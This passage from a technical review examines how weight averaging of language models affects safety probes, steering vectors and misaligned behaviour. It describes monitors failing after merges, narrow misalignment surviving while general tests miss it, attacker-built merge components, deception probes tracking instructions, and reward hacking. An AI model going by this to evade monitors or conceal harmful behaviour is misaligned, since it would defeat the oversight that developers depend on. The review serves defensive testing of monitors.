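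Any temperature correction should be fitted on data separate from the final test data, and the ensemble should get its own correction before the comparison. A single value of β can't correct every calibration error. If the averaged model is underconfident on common inputs and overconfident on rare ones, raising β improves calibration on the common inputs but worsens it on the rare ones.

An overall score can also hide a loss in a small group. Consider 1,000 test questions, 50 of them in a dialect that is rare in the training data:

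| Questions | Member: correct | Averaged model: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Standard language (950) | 860 | 875 |
| Dialect (50) | 40 | 25 |
| All (1,000) | 900 | 900 |

Both models score 90%, but accuracy on the dialect has dropped from 80% to 50%. With so few questions, one should check whether chance could explain the drop, which is easy because both models answered the same questions. Suppose that 17 dialect answers changed from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Wortsman and colleagues used such a test, McNemar's, to compare their soups with single models. It's best to choose the groups before looking at the results, because with many groups, some will show a large drop by chance.

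For free-form text, exact agreement is too strict, because two good answers rarely use the same words. Graders can instead judge whether each answer is correct or acceptable and compare those judgements example by example. If the models sample their tokens, each member should answer the same prompts twice, because the disagreement between its two answers is the minimum to expect between different models.

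## Reading an averaged model with probes

A probe can flag a dangerous request before the model starts its answer, but only if the model's activations resemble those the probe was trained on. Averaging the weights changes the activations, so a probe may fail on an averaged model even when the model's answers match those of the checkpoints that were averaged.

Averaging and probes can be combined in three ways, which are easy to confuse. Let a₁ to aₖ be the members' activations on an input, and a\* the averaged model's activations on the same input.

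| Operation | Score |
|---|---|
| Average several probes trained on one model | w̄·a + b̄ |
| Apply one member's probe to the averaged model | w₁·a\* + b₁ |
| Average the probes of different members and apply the result to the averaged model | w̄·a\* + b̄ |

### Several probes on one model

Developers may have several probes for one model because each probe learned from a different sample of the data. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained five for every combination of model, property and layer, each on a different 85% of the training examples. All such probes read the same activations a, so

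[(w₁·a + b₁) + … + (wₖ·a + bₖ)]/k = w̄·a + b̄.

This is exact for every input, and one averaged probe can replace all k of them.

Averaging probabilities can give a different result from averaging scores, because a probe converts its score to a probability with an S-shaped function. Suppose three probes give scores of 5, −2 and −2. The averaged probe gives the mean score, 0.33, which corresponds to a probability of 0.58. The separate probabilities are 0.99, 0.12 and 0.12, and their mean is 0.41. With a cut-off of 0.5, the averaged probe flags the request, but the mean of the separate probabilities is too low to flag it.

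A probe with much larger weights than the others dominates their average. The mean of (10, 0) and (0, 1) is (5, 0.5), which points in almost the same direction as the first probe. Rescaling the probes to have the same spread of scores on harmless requests avoids this.

The averaged probe needs its own threshold too. Suppose two probes' scores on harmless requests each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. At a threshold of 2.33, each probe flags 1% of harmless requests. Averaging cancels some of the noise and lowers the standard deviation to 0.87, so the averaged probe flags only 0.36% at the same threshold.

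### One member's probe on the averaged model

If activations average linearly, so that a\* is the mean of a₁ to aₖ, then

w₁·a\* + b₁ = [(w₁·a₁ + b₁) + … + (w₁·aₖ + b₁)]/k.

A probe's score on the averaged model is the mean of its scores on all the members, including those it was not trained on. If a probe gives a dangerous request a score of 2 on the member it was trained on and 0 on nine others, it gives that request 0.2 on the average of all ten.

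Zhou and colleagues found that, in image classifiers, the averaged model's activations match the mean of the members' activations, but only up to a positive scale factor. That factor can change a probe's classification. Suppose the probe's score is w·a − 3 and w·a has a mean of 4 over the members, so the score should be 1. If the averaged model's activations point in the right direction but are only 60% as long, the score is 2.4 − 3 = −0.6. If the factor is the same for every input, the inputs keep their ranking and a new threshold corrects the error. If it varies, the ranking can change as well. Zhou and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on length, so their results can't show whether the factor varies.

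There is less evidence for language models. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) mixed the weights of an ordinary instruction-following model with those of a reasoning model. At one token, over 50 mathematics problems, the mixtures' activations formed a continuous path between those of the two original models. The original models' activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer. They may still be too far apart for some probes, because two vectors of length 100 with a similarity of 0.99 are about 14 apart. If the property of interest shifts the activations by only 10, the difference between the models is larger than the shift the probe has to detect.

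*Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging* (2024) and *SurgeryV2* (2024) report a clear gap between a merged model's features and those of the model fine-tuned for each task. *Representation Surgery* found this gap with plain weight averaging and with two more elaborate merging methods, and merged models with a smaller gap performed better. The gap can exist even if averaging the weights also averages the features, since the mean of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1), which differs from both. A probe trained on one member would then have to read features that differ from the ones it was trained on.

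In language models, the gap depends on a token's position in the text, according to *DARTS* (2026), so a probe that reads only the last token of a prompt may lose more or less than one that reads every token. Some probes first standardize the activations using a stored mean and spread. Both need to be measured again on the averaged model, because each of its layers receives input from other averaged layers. *CrossMean* (2026) points out that statistics collected from the members don't describe those inputs.

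### Averaging probes from different members

For two members whose activations average linearly, leaving out the biases, the averaged probe gives

½(w₁ + w₂) · ½(a₁ + a₂) = ¼(w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + w₁·a₂ + w₂·a₁).

The mean of each probe's score on its own member is ½(w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂). Subtracting one from the other leaves

¼(w₁ − w₂)·(a₁ − a₂).

The averaged probe therefore gives the expected score only if this product is zero, as it is when both members have the same probe or the same activations. With more than two members, the gap is the mean of (wᵢ − w̄)·(aᵢ − ā).

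Suppose a dangerous request produces activations of (2, 0) in one member and (0, 2) in the other, and their probes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each probe scores 2 on its own member and 0 on the other, because the two members use separate activations. The averaged probe is (½, ½) and the averaged activations are (1, 1), so the score is 1. With a threshold of 1.5, both members' probes catch the request but the averaged probe misses it. With ten members that each use a separate activation, the score would fall to 0.2.

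Training fits each probe to its own member's activations, so the differences between the probes tend to align with the differences between the members. When they do, the gap is positive and the averaged score is too low. The averaged score can also be too high. If one member has activation 3 and probe weight 1, and the other has activation 6 and probe weight ½, both score 3. The averaged probe scores 0.75 · 4.5 = 3.375 on the averaged activation, which is the same error as in the average of the |x| network and its rescaled copy.

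Reordered hidden units cause a worse failure, as with the two |x| probes that averaged to zero. An engineer who reorders one network's units before averaging must reorder its probe's weights in the same way.

### How frozen probes cope with changed weights

A short literature search found no study that trains probes for deception, refusal or anything else on individual checkpoints and then tests them on the averaged model. Such a study may well exist. The closest evidence comes from studies that keep a probe fixed while changing the model.

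Duan did this with two language models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four kinds of probe. The main measure was AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, whether the adapter ran alongside the base model or was folded into its weights. Duan calls the folded version "merged", though it contains only one adapter, not several members. Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, caused a drop that large in only 2% of cases.

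How much a probe suffered depended on the property. These figures cover all the updates, including quantization:

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false positives | Cases with a drop of 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes ("refusal-compliance") | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |
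| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |

A small fall in AUROC can hide a large drop in detection at the strict thresholds that monitors need. For harmful requests, AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share that the probe caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by ten percentage points.

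Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the property, but in a somewhat different direction. This is encouraging for averaging. A probe trained on the base model should also be disrupted less than in Duan's tests, because the plain average of a base model and its fine-tuned version contains only half of the adapter's change, but nobody seems to have checked this.

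The stability of the refusal probes may not be general. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also took its prompts from XSTest, and found that ordinary probes clearly deteriorated after fine-tuning on refusals. To counter this, the paper describes each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples instead of by its raw coordinates. One version reduced the deterioration, but a version with local reference points made it worse on the larger of two models. *Rift* (2026) used a similar idea to detect deception. Its detector, built on Qwen, worked on two unrelated model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, although less reliably when honest and deceptive prompts had the same length.

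*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can decrease during fine-tuning while the unwanted behaviour continues. If an averaged model scores lower on a deception probe than its members do, it isn't necessarily less deceptive, because the probe may be reading the wrong direction.

### Translating probes and steering vectors between models

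Another approach is to translate a probe from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran two language models on the same text and fitted a linear map, plus a constant, from one model's activations to the other's. Fitting the map needs no labels. Averaged over eight tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate on mapped activations from the larger Pythia-160m as a probe trained on Pythia-160m itself.

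They also moved steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behaviour, in this case to make it answer in another language. The vectors transferred well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and did better for more common languages. All the pairs came from the same family and shared a tokenizer.

Probes and steering vectors need different translations. Suppose model B's first activation is always twice model A's. A steering vector of (1, 0) in A becomes (2, 0) in B, because B needs a larger push for the same effect. A probe of (1, 0) in A becomes (½, 0) in B, because it has to undo the doubling to give the same score. In general, if M maps B's activations back to A's, then

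w·(Ma) = (Mᵀw)·a,

so the translated probe is Mᵀw. A steering vector instead goes through the map from A to B.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied these two rules to three models from different families: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on each of the six ordered pairs of models, for a total of 12 comparisons. The translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a translated probe that keeps 85% has an AUROC of 0.90. The translated steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

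The contrast between probes and steering is weaker than it looks. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. AUROC also can't rise above 1, so a good probe can lose much of its separation between the two classes without losing much AUROC. The probes kept 65–79% of that separation, and by this measure they did better than steering in nine comparisons. Part of the loss in steering may come from the maps, which fitted ordinary text better than the texts about the two concepts.

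Within a single model, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered the model. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the usual steering vector when both had the same side effects on unrelated text. In Gemma, the usual steering vector steered the model but barely worked as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60. A probe that still works after averaging is therefore no evidence that the matching steering vector does, so the two need to be tested separately.

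### Combining steering vectors

Steering vectors should, in one respect, be easier to average than probes. A steering vector is usually the mean activation on examples with a property minus the mean activation on examples without it. If activations average linearly, the average of the members' steering vectors therefore equals the steering vector computed from the averaged model. The average of their trained probes may not equal a probe trained on the averaged model, because training also adjusts a probe's direction to how much the examples vary within each class.

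However, the average may be shorter than the originals, in which case the strength of the push needs adjusting. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have length 2, but their mean, (1, 1), has length 1.41. The algebra also doesn't show how the averaged model's later layers will respond.

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derived steering vectors directly from adapters. If adapter k enters the weights at strength sₖ, the activations h of a layer are approximately

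h(s) ≈ h(0) + s₁·∂h/∂s₁ + … + sₖ·∂h/∂sₖ,

with the derivatives taken at the base model. Each derivative is the direction in which one adapter pushes the activations. Its mean over many prompts gives a fixed steering vector, and the vectors for several adapters can simply be added together. The error of the approximation for a given prompt is at most proportional to the curvature and to s₁² + … + sₖ². Three adapters at full strength make that sum 3, whereas a plain average, with each at one third, makes it ⅓. The bound is then at most a ninth as large.

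The experiments combined adapters at full strength, so the results concern sums and not plain averages. Kunda and colleagues trained adapters for three writing styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) on three small models, and tested every combination of styles. A classifier judged how often the output showed each requested style:

| Method | Where it acts | Style present |
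|---|---|---|
| Merged adapters, plain sum | All layers | 78.2% |
| Merged adapters, with corrections that reduce the curvature | All layers | 79.9% |
| Steering vectors from the plain sum | One layer | 42.6% |
| Steering vectors from the corrected merge | One layer | 46.4% |
| Best rival steering method | One layer | 30.3% |

The new vectors beat the other steering methods on average, but most of the lead came from Qwen. On Gemma, the best new version scored 32.0% and the best rival 31.3%. The gap between the vectors and the merged adapters has at least two possible causes. The vectors apply the same change to every prompt, while the adapters' change varies with the prompt, and the vectors act on only one layer. Whatever the cause, a steering vector derived from a merge shouldn't be treated as a substitute for the merged weights. None of the three styles concerns safety.

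### Why the old threshold can fail

Many probes raise an alarm only when their score reaches a threshold, which developers often set so that 1% of harmless requests set off the alarm. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, froze both the probe and the threshold and then replaced the model with an updated version. In 18 comparisons using 16 pairs of public models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so checking AUROC alone would have missed every failure.

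A change in the length of the activations can have the opposite effect. Suppose harmless requests have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. If averaging halves every score, AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold now catches only 26% of the harmful requests. It also flags only about two harmless requests in a million, so someone who checks only the false positive rate could think the monitor had improved.

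Resetting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and chose the threshold that 1% of them exceeded, which required no new labels. Across the nine comparisons in the first half of the study, this brought the mean false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The prompts have to resemble the requests the model will really receive, and there have to be enough of them. With 1,000 prompts, only about ten lie above the threshold, so the true rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.7%.

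This step is still needed after translating the new activations back into the old model's coordinates. Duan found that this realignment repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it, but counted a probe as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70. When Shire and Kim tested realignment at the old threshold, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map and in 13 of 27 with another.

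### Testing probes on the averaged model

The following procedure works for any weight average:

1. Before averaging, test each member's probe on that member with a kind of data that its training didn't include. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checked its probes in this way before using them on fine-tuned checkpoints. A probe that fails here was already weak before the merge.
2. Collect labelled examples for the averaged model and save its activations at the same layer and token position. Divide the examples into three parts, for training, for setting thresholds and for the final test.
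3. Run the old probes with their old thresholds on the test part. Record the AUROC, the false-positive rate and the share of positive examples they catch.
4. Reset the thresholds on harmless examples from the threshold part, then measure again on the test part.
5. Train a fresh probe on the averaged model's activations, set its threshold in the same way, and compare it with the old ones.

Whether the old labels can be reused depends on what the probe is supposed to detect. If it detects harmful requests, they still apply. If it detects something the model does, such as lying or refusing, the averaged model has to answer the prompts itself and someone has to label its answers. A prompt that asks for a lie isn't enough to label an answer deceptive, because the model may still answer correctly. In the test data of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), models had answered correctly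 in 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive. The probe scored those the same as successful lies, so it was detecting the instruction to deceive rather than the deception.

The two-member example from earlier shows how to read the results. Suppose harmless requests are centred on (0, 0), and both activations have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, in the members and in the averaged model. On its own member, each probe catches 95% of dangerous requests at a threshold of 1.16, which gives 1% false positives. On the averaged model, the results are:

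| Probe | Threshold | False positives | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's probe | Old (1.16) | 1% | 37% |
| Averaged probe | Old (1.16) | 0.05% | 32% |
| Averaged probe | Reset (0.82) | 1% | 69% |
| Fresh probe | Set for this model | 1% | 69% |

The member's probe has exactly the target false-positive rate but misses most of the dangerous requests. Testing on harmless prompts alone can't detect these misses, so the test also needs labelled dangerous prompts. Resetting the threshold more than doubles the number of dangerous requests the averaged probe catches.

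The fresh probe does no better than the averaged one here, because (½, ½) is already the best direction for the averaged model. A fresh probe that is clearly better should replace the old one. If it only matches the old probe, as in this example, and both fall well short of the 95% on the members, the averaging has weakened the signal at that layer, and more training data for a linear probe won't recover it. Probing another layer might, but in Sadeghi and Becker's three models the best AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across layers from three eighths of the depth upwards. A developer who relies on the monitor may then have to choose members that lie closer together, or keep a single checkpoint whose probe still works.

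## Checking the safety behaviour of an averaged model

A failing probe matters less if the averaged model behaves safely, but the model's behaviour needs to be tested separately. The members' safety scores don't predict the averaged model's score well. Averaging can preserve a member's harmful behaviour, remove it, or remove only the part that a standard test would detect.

### Misalignment carried over from a member

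Hammoud and colleagues gave an early warning in a 2024 paper subtitled *One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. According to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026), the paper found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise safety. To address this, Hammoud and colleagues generated safety examples and used them to set the proportions of the merge.

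*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites the same work for a stronger claim, that a merge can be highly misaligned even if every member is safe on its own. That work's subtitle fits only the weaker claim, since it assumes a bad member. The difference matters because testing the members would reveal an unsafe one but could not rule out an unsafe merge of safe ones. An attacker can also prepare a component that looks safe alone but makes the merged model unsafe, according to *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026).

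Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, measured how much of a member's misalignment survives averaging. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned to give one kind of bad advice ("narrow" misalignment) also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions ("broad" misalignment). They used public LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

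If D₁ is the weight change from the harmful adapter and D₂ the change from its partner, the merge adds

(1 − λ)D₁ + λD₂

to the frozen model, so λ is the partner's share. In the main tests with harmless partners, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled D₂ to the same size as D₁ in each part of the network. A language model then judged the merged model's answers to eight general questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. The misalignment rate is the share of coherent answers that the judge rated as misaligned.

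| Partner's share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

The table shows how much broad misalignment remained, as a percentage of a baseline that differs between rows. If the partner is misaligned, the baseline is the weighted mean of the two members' rates. If the partner is harmless, it is the rate of the harmful adapter alone.

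The two misaligned adapters had learned different bad advice, but both had become broadly misaligned, and their merge kept 83–96% of that misalignment. When a misaligned adapter was merged in equal shares with a harmless one, only about 1% of its misalignment rate remained, although the mean of the two adapters' rates would be half of it. The mean of the members' scores therefore predicted the merged model's score fairly well when both members were misaligned, but very poorly when only one was.

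This limits the claim that one misaligned model makes the merged model misaligned, at least for adapters of equal size. Zhou and Rodolà also merged adapters without rescaling them. A partner trained for retrieval removed both the broad and the narrow misalignment at a share of only 10%, so the result depends on which partner is used as well as on its share.

### Why a test for broad misalignment can miss narrow harm

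Zhou and Rodolà measured the narrow behaviour by asking the same eight kinds of question in the adapter's own domain. In the medical version, for example, a doctor asks about making money quickly. With a harmless partner at a 40% share, the medical adapter for Qwen kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its narrow misalignment.

Suppose the adapter alone gives harmful answers to 30% of general questions and 60% of medical ones. After this merge, the rates would be 3% and 22%. A developer who asked only general questions would see few harmful answers and miss the much higher rate on medical ones.

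Zhou and Rodolà compared the two behaviours for four adapters at seven shares each. The narrow behaviour survived significantly better in 22 of the 28 comparisons, and the broad behaviour in none. The other six were mostly at the ends of the range of shares, where the partner had barely changed anything or both behaviours had almost disappeared. Two more harmless partners, tested on the Llama adapters, gave another 22 significant results out of 28. The size of the gap varied a lot. When the partner was random numbers, at a 25% share, the medical adapter for Qwen kept 38% of its broad misalignment and 67% of its narrow misalignment, while the financial adapter kept 87% and 88%.

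The merging method also matters. With a 10% harmless share on Qwen, a plain average kept 85% of both behaviours, while TIES kept 48% of the broad behaviour and 66% of the narrow one. TIES removed more of the harm but left a gap between the two behaviours, which the plain average did not do at this share. At equal shares, both behaviours were close to zero with every method. A misleading test result is therefore most likely when the harmful adapter has the larger share.

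A threshold can cause the same mixing share to weaken two behaviours by different amounts. Suppose the adapter pushes the model towards harmful answers with a strength of 10 on medical questions and 6 on others, and the model answers harmfully whenever the push exceeds 4. Reducing the adapter's share to 60% lowers the pushes to 6 and 3.6, so the model still gives harmful answers to medical questions but not to others.

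To look for the cause inside the adapters, Zhou and Rodolà kept a random 60% of an adapter's weight changes, without combining it with another adapter. About 30% of the narrow behaviour survived on Qwen and 20% on Llama, while the broad behaviour never exceeded about 10%. They conclude that the adapter stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly. The largest weight changes matter most. Keeping only the largest quarter preserved 74% of the broad and 86% of the narrow behaviour on Qwen.

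All these measurements depend on a language model as judge. A second model agreed well with the judge (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), and one human agreed with it on 90% of 62 answers. The experiments merged only adapters, so they don't show the effect of averaging every parameter, including the embeddings and output layer, which the adapters don't change.

### An ability that no merge recreated

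Zhou and Rodolà found a different result for an ability that both parent models largely lacked before averaging. They used activation oracles, adapters that read another model's activations and answer questions about them. One parent was trained to classify activations and the other to answer questions about system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A third oracle was trained on both tasks together.

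The oracles had to name a secret word that developers had fine-tuned another model to conceal, a task none of them had trained on. The jointly trained oracle succeeded 23.7% of the time, and neither parent succeeded more than 9.5% of the time. Every merge of the parents scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 84% of the joint oracle's classification ability but only 53% of its ability to find the word.

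A weighted average can only produce combinations of its members' weight changes. Suppose the parents' changes are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and joint training gives (1, 1, 2). Every combination of the parents' changes has zero in the third position, so the closest one to the joint change is (1, 1, 0), which captures a third of its squared length. For the real oracles, the best combination captured 37% on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

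Zhou and Rodolà found that the missing part worked only when they added it to the best combination of the parents. It scored 0% when they added it to the original model by itself. When they added it gradually to the combination, the success rate rose almost in a straight line from 9.7% to 23.7%.

A developer therefore can't count on building a good auditing tool by merging partly trained ones. A single kind of oracle is also weak evidence for a general rule that merging can't create dangerous abilities that need joint training.

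### Refusal without recognition

Safety behaviour has several parts, and averaging can keep one and lose another. Choudhary and colleagues fully fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model, so their results aren't limited to adapters. One copy learned to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale. The other learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They then merged the two copies at equal shares:

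| Model | Correct harm grade | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusing model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Mean of the two models' scores | 38.9% | 44.4% | 86.9% |
| Average of their weights | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

The averaged model refused jailbreaks almost as often as the refusing model but had lost most of the grading skill, which a test of refusals alone would have missed. Three other merging methods gave 81–85% refusals and at most 12.9% correct grades.

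The refusing model's weight changes were four to five times as large as the other model's in every layer, and the two sets of changes were nearly perpendicular. If perpendicular changes have lengths of 4.5 and 1, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the larger and 0.22 with the smaller. Averaging two models equally therefore doesn't give them equal influence on the result. This also qualifies the reassuring result above for harmless partners, because in the main tests those partners were the same size as the harmful adapter.

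The difference in training set size does not fully explain this result. The refusing model had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grading model on 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on 9,000 examples, a plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly. Merging with DARE-TIES now favoured the opposite model from before, and the merged model graded 20.0% of prompts correctly and refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks.

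It's also unclear how much the averaged model had forgotten. Random guessing among four grades would be right about 25% of the time, so a score of 12.7% suggests that the model often gave no usable grade. The original Gemma scored 0.3%, which probably reflects the required answer format more than an inability to recognise harm. The averaged model may still detect how harmful a prompt is but refuse to grade it. A new probe trained on its activations could help distinguish these explanations.

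### Merging to restore safety

Fine-tuning a safe model on ordinary data can weaken its refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tried to restore them by averaging the fine-tuned model with the original, safer model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA for four tasks, using three seeds each, and chose the mixing proportion based on task performance. They needed no safety data.

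These are the shares of harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a set of 330, that drew an unsafe answer:

| Fine-tuned for | After fine-tuning | After a plain merge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.85% | 4.06% |
| Reasoning | 14.80% | 6.38% |
| Writing code | 11.67% | 4.27% |
| Using tools | 3.45% | 2.44% |

The original model's rate was 1.22%, so merging repaired most, but not all, of the damage. Task performance stayed the same or rose slightly. SLERP and DARE, which are more elaborate methods, did much worse on the medical model, with rates of 24.27% and 23.41% respectively. SLERP follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line.

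The results varied between models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, merging lowered the unsafe rate from 9.79% to 1.92%, below the original model's 5.85%. For Gemma-2B-it, merging lowered it from 7.03% to 4.60%, still above the original model's 3.04%.

Averaging a LoRA fine-tuned model with its base model only scales the adapter down. Zhou and Rodolà found that scaling down a harmful adapter on its own also tended to remove broad misalignment before narrow misalignment. This was not a problem for Farn and colleagues, who fine-tuned on harmless data and left contaminated data to future work. If their data had contained bad medical advice, though, the merged model might have refused the general harmful requests in HEx-PHI while still giving some of that advice.

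MergeAlign adds safety to a specialist that may never have had it. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, start from a base model θ, a specialist θ_d and a general instruction-tuned model θ_a, and compute

θ + (θ_d − θ) + (θ_a − θ).

The method adds the two changes at full strength, whereas a plain average would halve each one. In tests on medical and financial models built from Llama-3-8B, it matched the safety of the instruction-tuned model with little loss of specialist knowledge. On one set of risky prompts, 99.67% of the medical model's answers were safe, compared with 81.46% after direct safety training with an adapter and 89.55% after direct safety training with full fine-tuning. Both of these directly trained versions also scored lower on medical tests.

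Thakkar and colleagues also tried SLERP, which scored about ten points worse on safety. They suggest that the models' parameters interfered with each other. A simpler explanation is that SLERP interpolates between the two models, so it applies only part of the safety change. The method also failed on a mathematics specialist from the Qwen-2.5 family, where both safety and mathematical skill fell, but it worked well on a code specialist from the same family.

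Other methods try to change less of the specialist. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera et al., 2025) merges only selected layers of a fine-tuned model with those of a safe one. According to Roy and colleagues, it compares the direction of each layer's change with the safe model and corrects only the layers that deviate. They report that it consistently reduced harmful output on Llama-2 and Qwen models with little loss of usefulness.

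Roy and colleagues' own method, AlignMerge, searches for merged weights with a low total of three costs:

1. Distance from the specialist models, with sensitive parameters counting for more.
2. Movement away from the safe model in directions that matter for alignment.
3. Any shortfall in a measure of alignment below a chosen minimum.

In their two-parameter example, the penalty for moving along the sensitive direction is nine times the squared distance, so a step of 1 in that direction is penalised as much as a step of 3 in the other. The merged model can therefore gain new skills mainly through changes that should affect safety less.

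Roy and colleagues say that AlignMerge improved alignment on five model families compared with SafeMERGE, MergeAlign and two other methods, while being at least as useful as the best specialist. However, one of their main measures, the Alignment Quality Index, is also part of the objective the method minimises, so a better index is weak evidence of better behaviour. The toxicity scores and a separate language model's ratings are more independent. AlignMerge also needs information about which directions affect alignment, while the plain merge of Farn and colleagues needs only the two models.

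### Merging back towards the base model

Averaging can also weaken safety when developers use it for another purpose. Instruction tuning makes language models badly overconfident, and Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, reduce the problem by merging an instruction-tuned model with its base model. For Gemma-3-12B, with safety measured on ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, they report:

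| Share of instruction-tuned model | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | Calibration error on MMLU-Pro | Instruction following | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 90% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 100% | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

The equal mixture had half the calibration error of the instruction-tuned model and was more accurate than either parent on the knowledge test. But it followed instructions far less reliably, and its safety score was no better than the base model's.

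Mixing in just 10% of the base model removed 65% of the safety gain from instruction tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same mixture lowered the safety score from the instruction-tuned model's 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. Farn and colleagues' merges kept much more safety at far more even proportions, but they mixed a safe model with a descendant that had lost some of its safety, whereas the base models here had never had safety training. They also measured answers to harmful requests instead of toxic language.

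Hu and colleagues acknowledge the risk but argue that the base model sets a "Safety Floor". They say a merge that is at least as safe as the base model adds no new danger, since anyone can already download the base model. They also claim that any merge of the two models must be at least that safe.

Their own results don't support this claim. All nine Qwen mixtures scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, below the base model's 60.3. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge where lower scores are safer, every Gemma mixture scored between 57.2 and 58.8, while the base model scored 56.2 and the instruction-tuned model 56.4. These differences are small, and similar mixtures aren't independent tests, so they may not reflect a real increase in danger. They still show that the floor is an assumption. Averaging doesn't guarantee it either, since an averaged network can behave in ways that neither member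 does.

The argument also relies on safety being a single quantity. A base model may have weak safeguards but also follow instructions badly, which makes it less useful to someone with harmful aims. The Gemma mixture with 90% instruction tuning followed instructions 76.2% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the base model, but had lost most of its advantage over the base model on toxic language. It could be more dangerous than the base model even with a higher ToxiGen score.

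The base model may be the right comparison for someone deciding whether to publish another open model, but a company that wants to replace its instruction-tuned assistant with a better calibrated merge should compare the merge with that assistant. Hu and colleagues call for rigorous safety testing before anyone deploys such a merge.

### Averaged reward models

Developers can also average the models they use in training. A reward model scores answers to imitate human preferences, and reinforcement learning then trains a language model to earn high scores. The language model may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may write longer answers because the reward model favours length.

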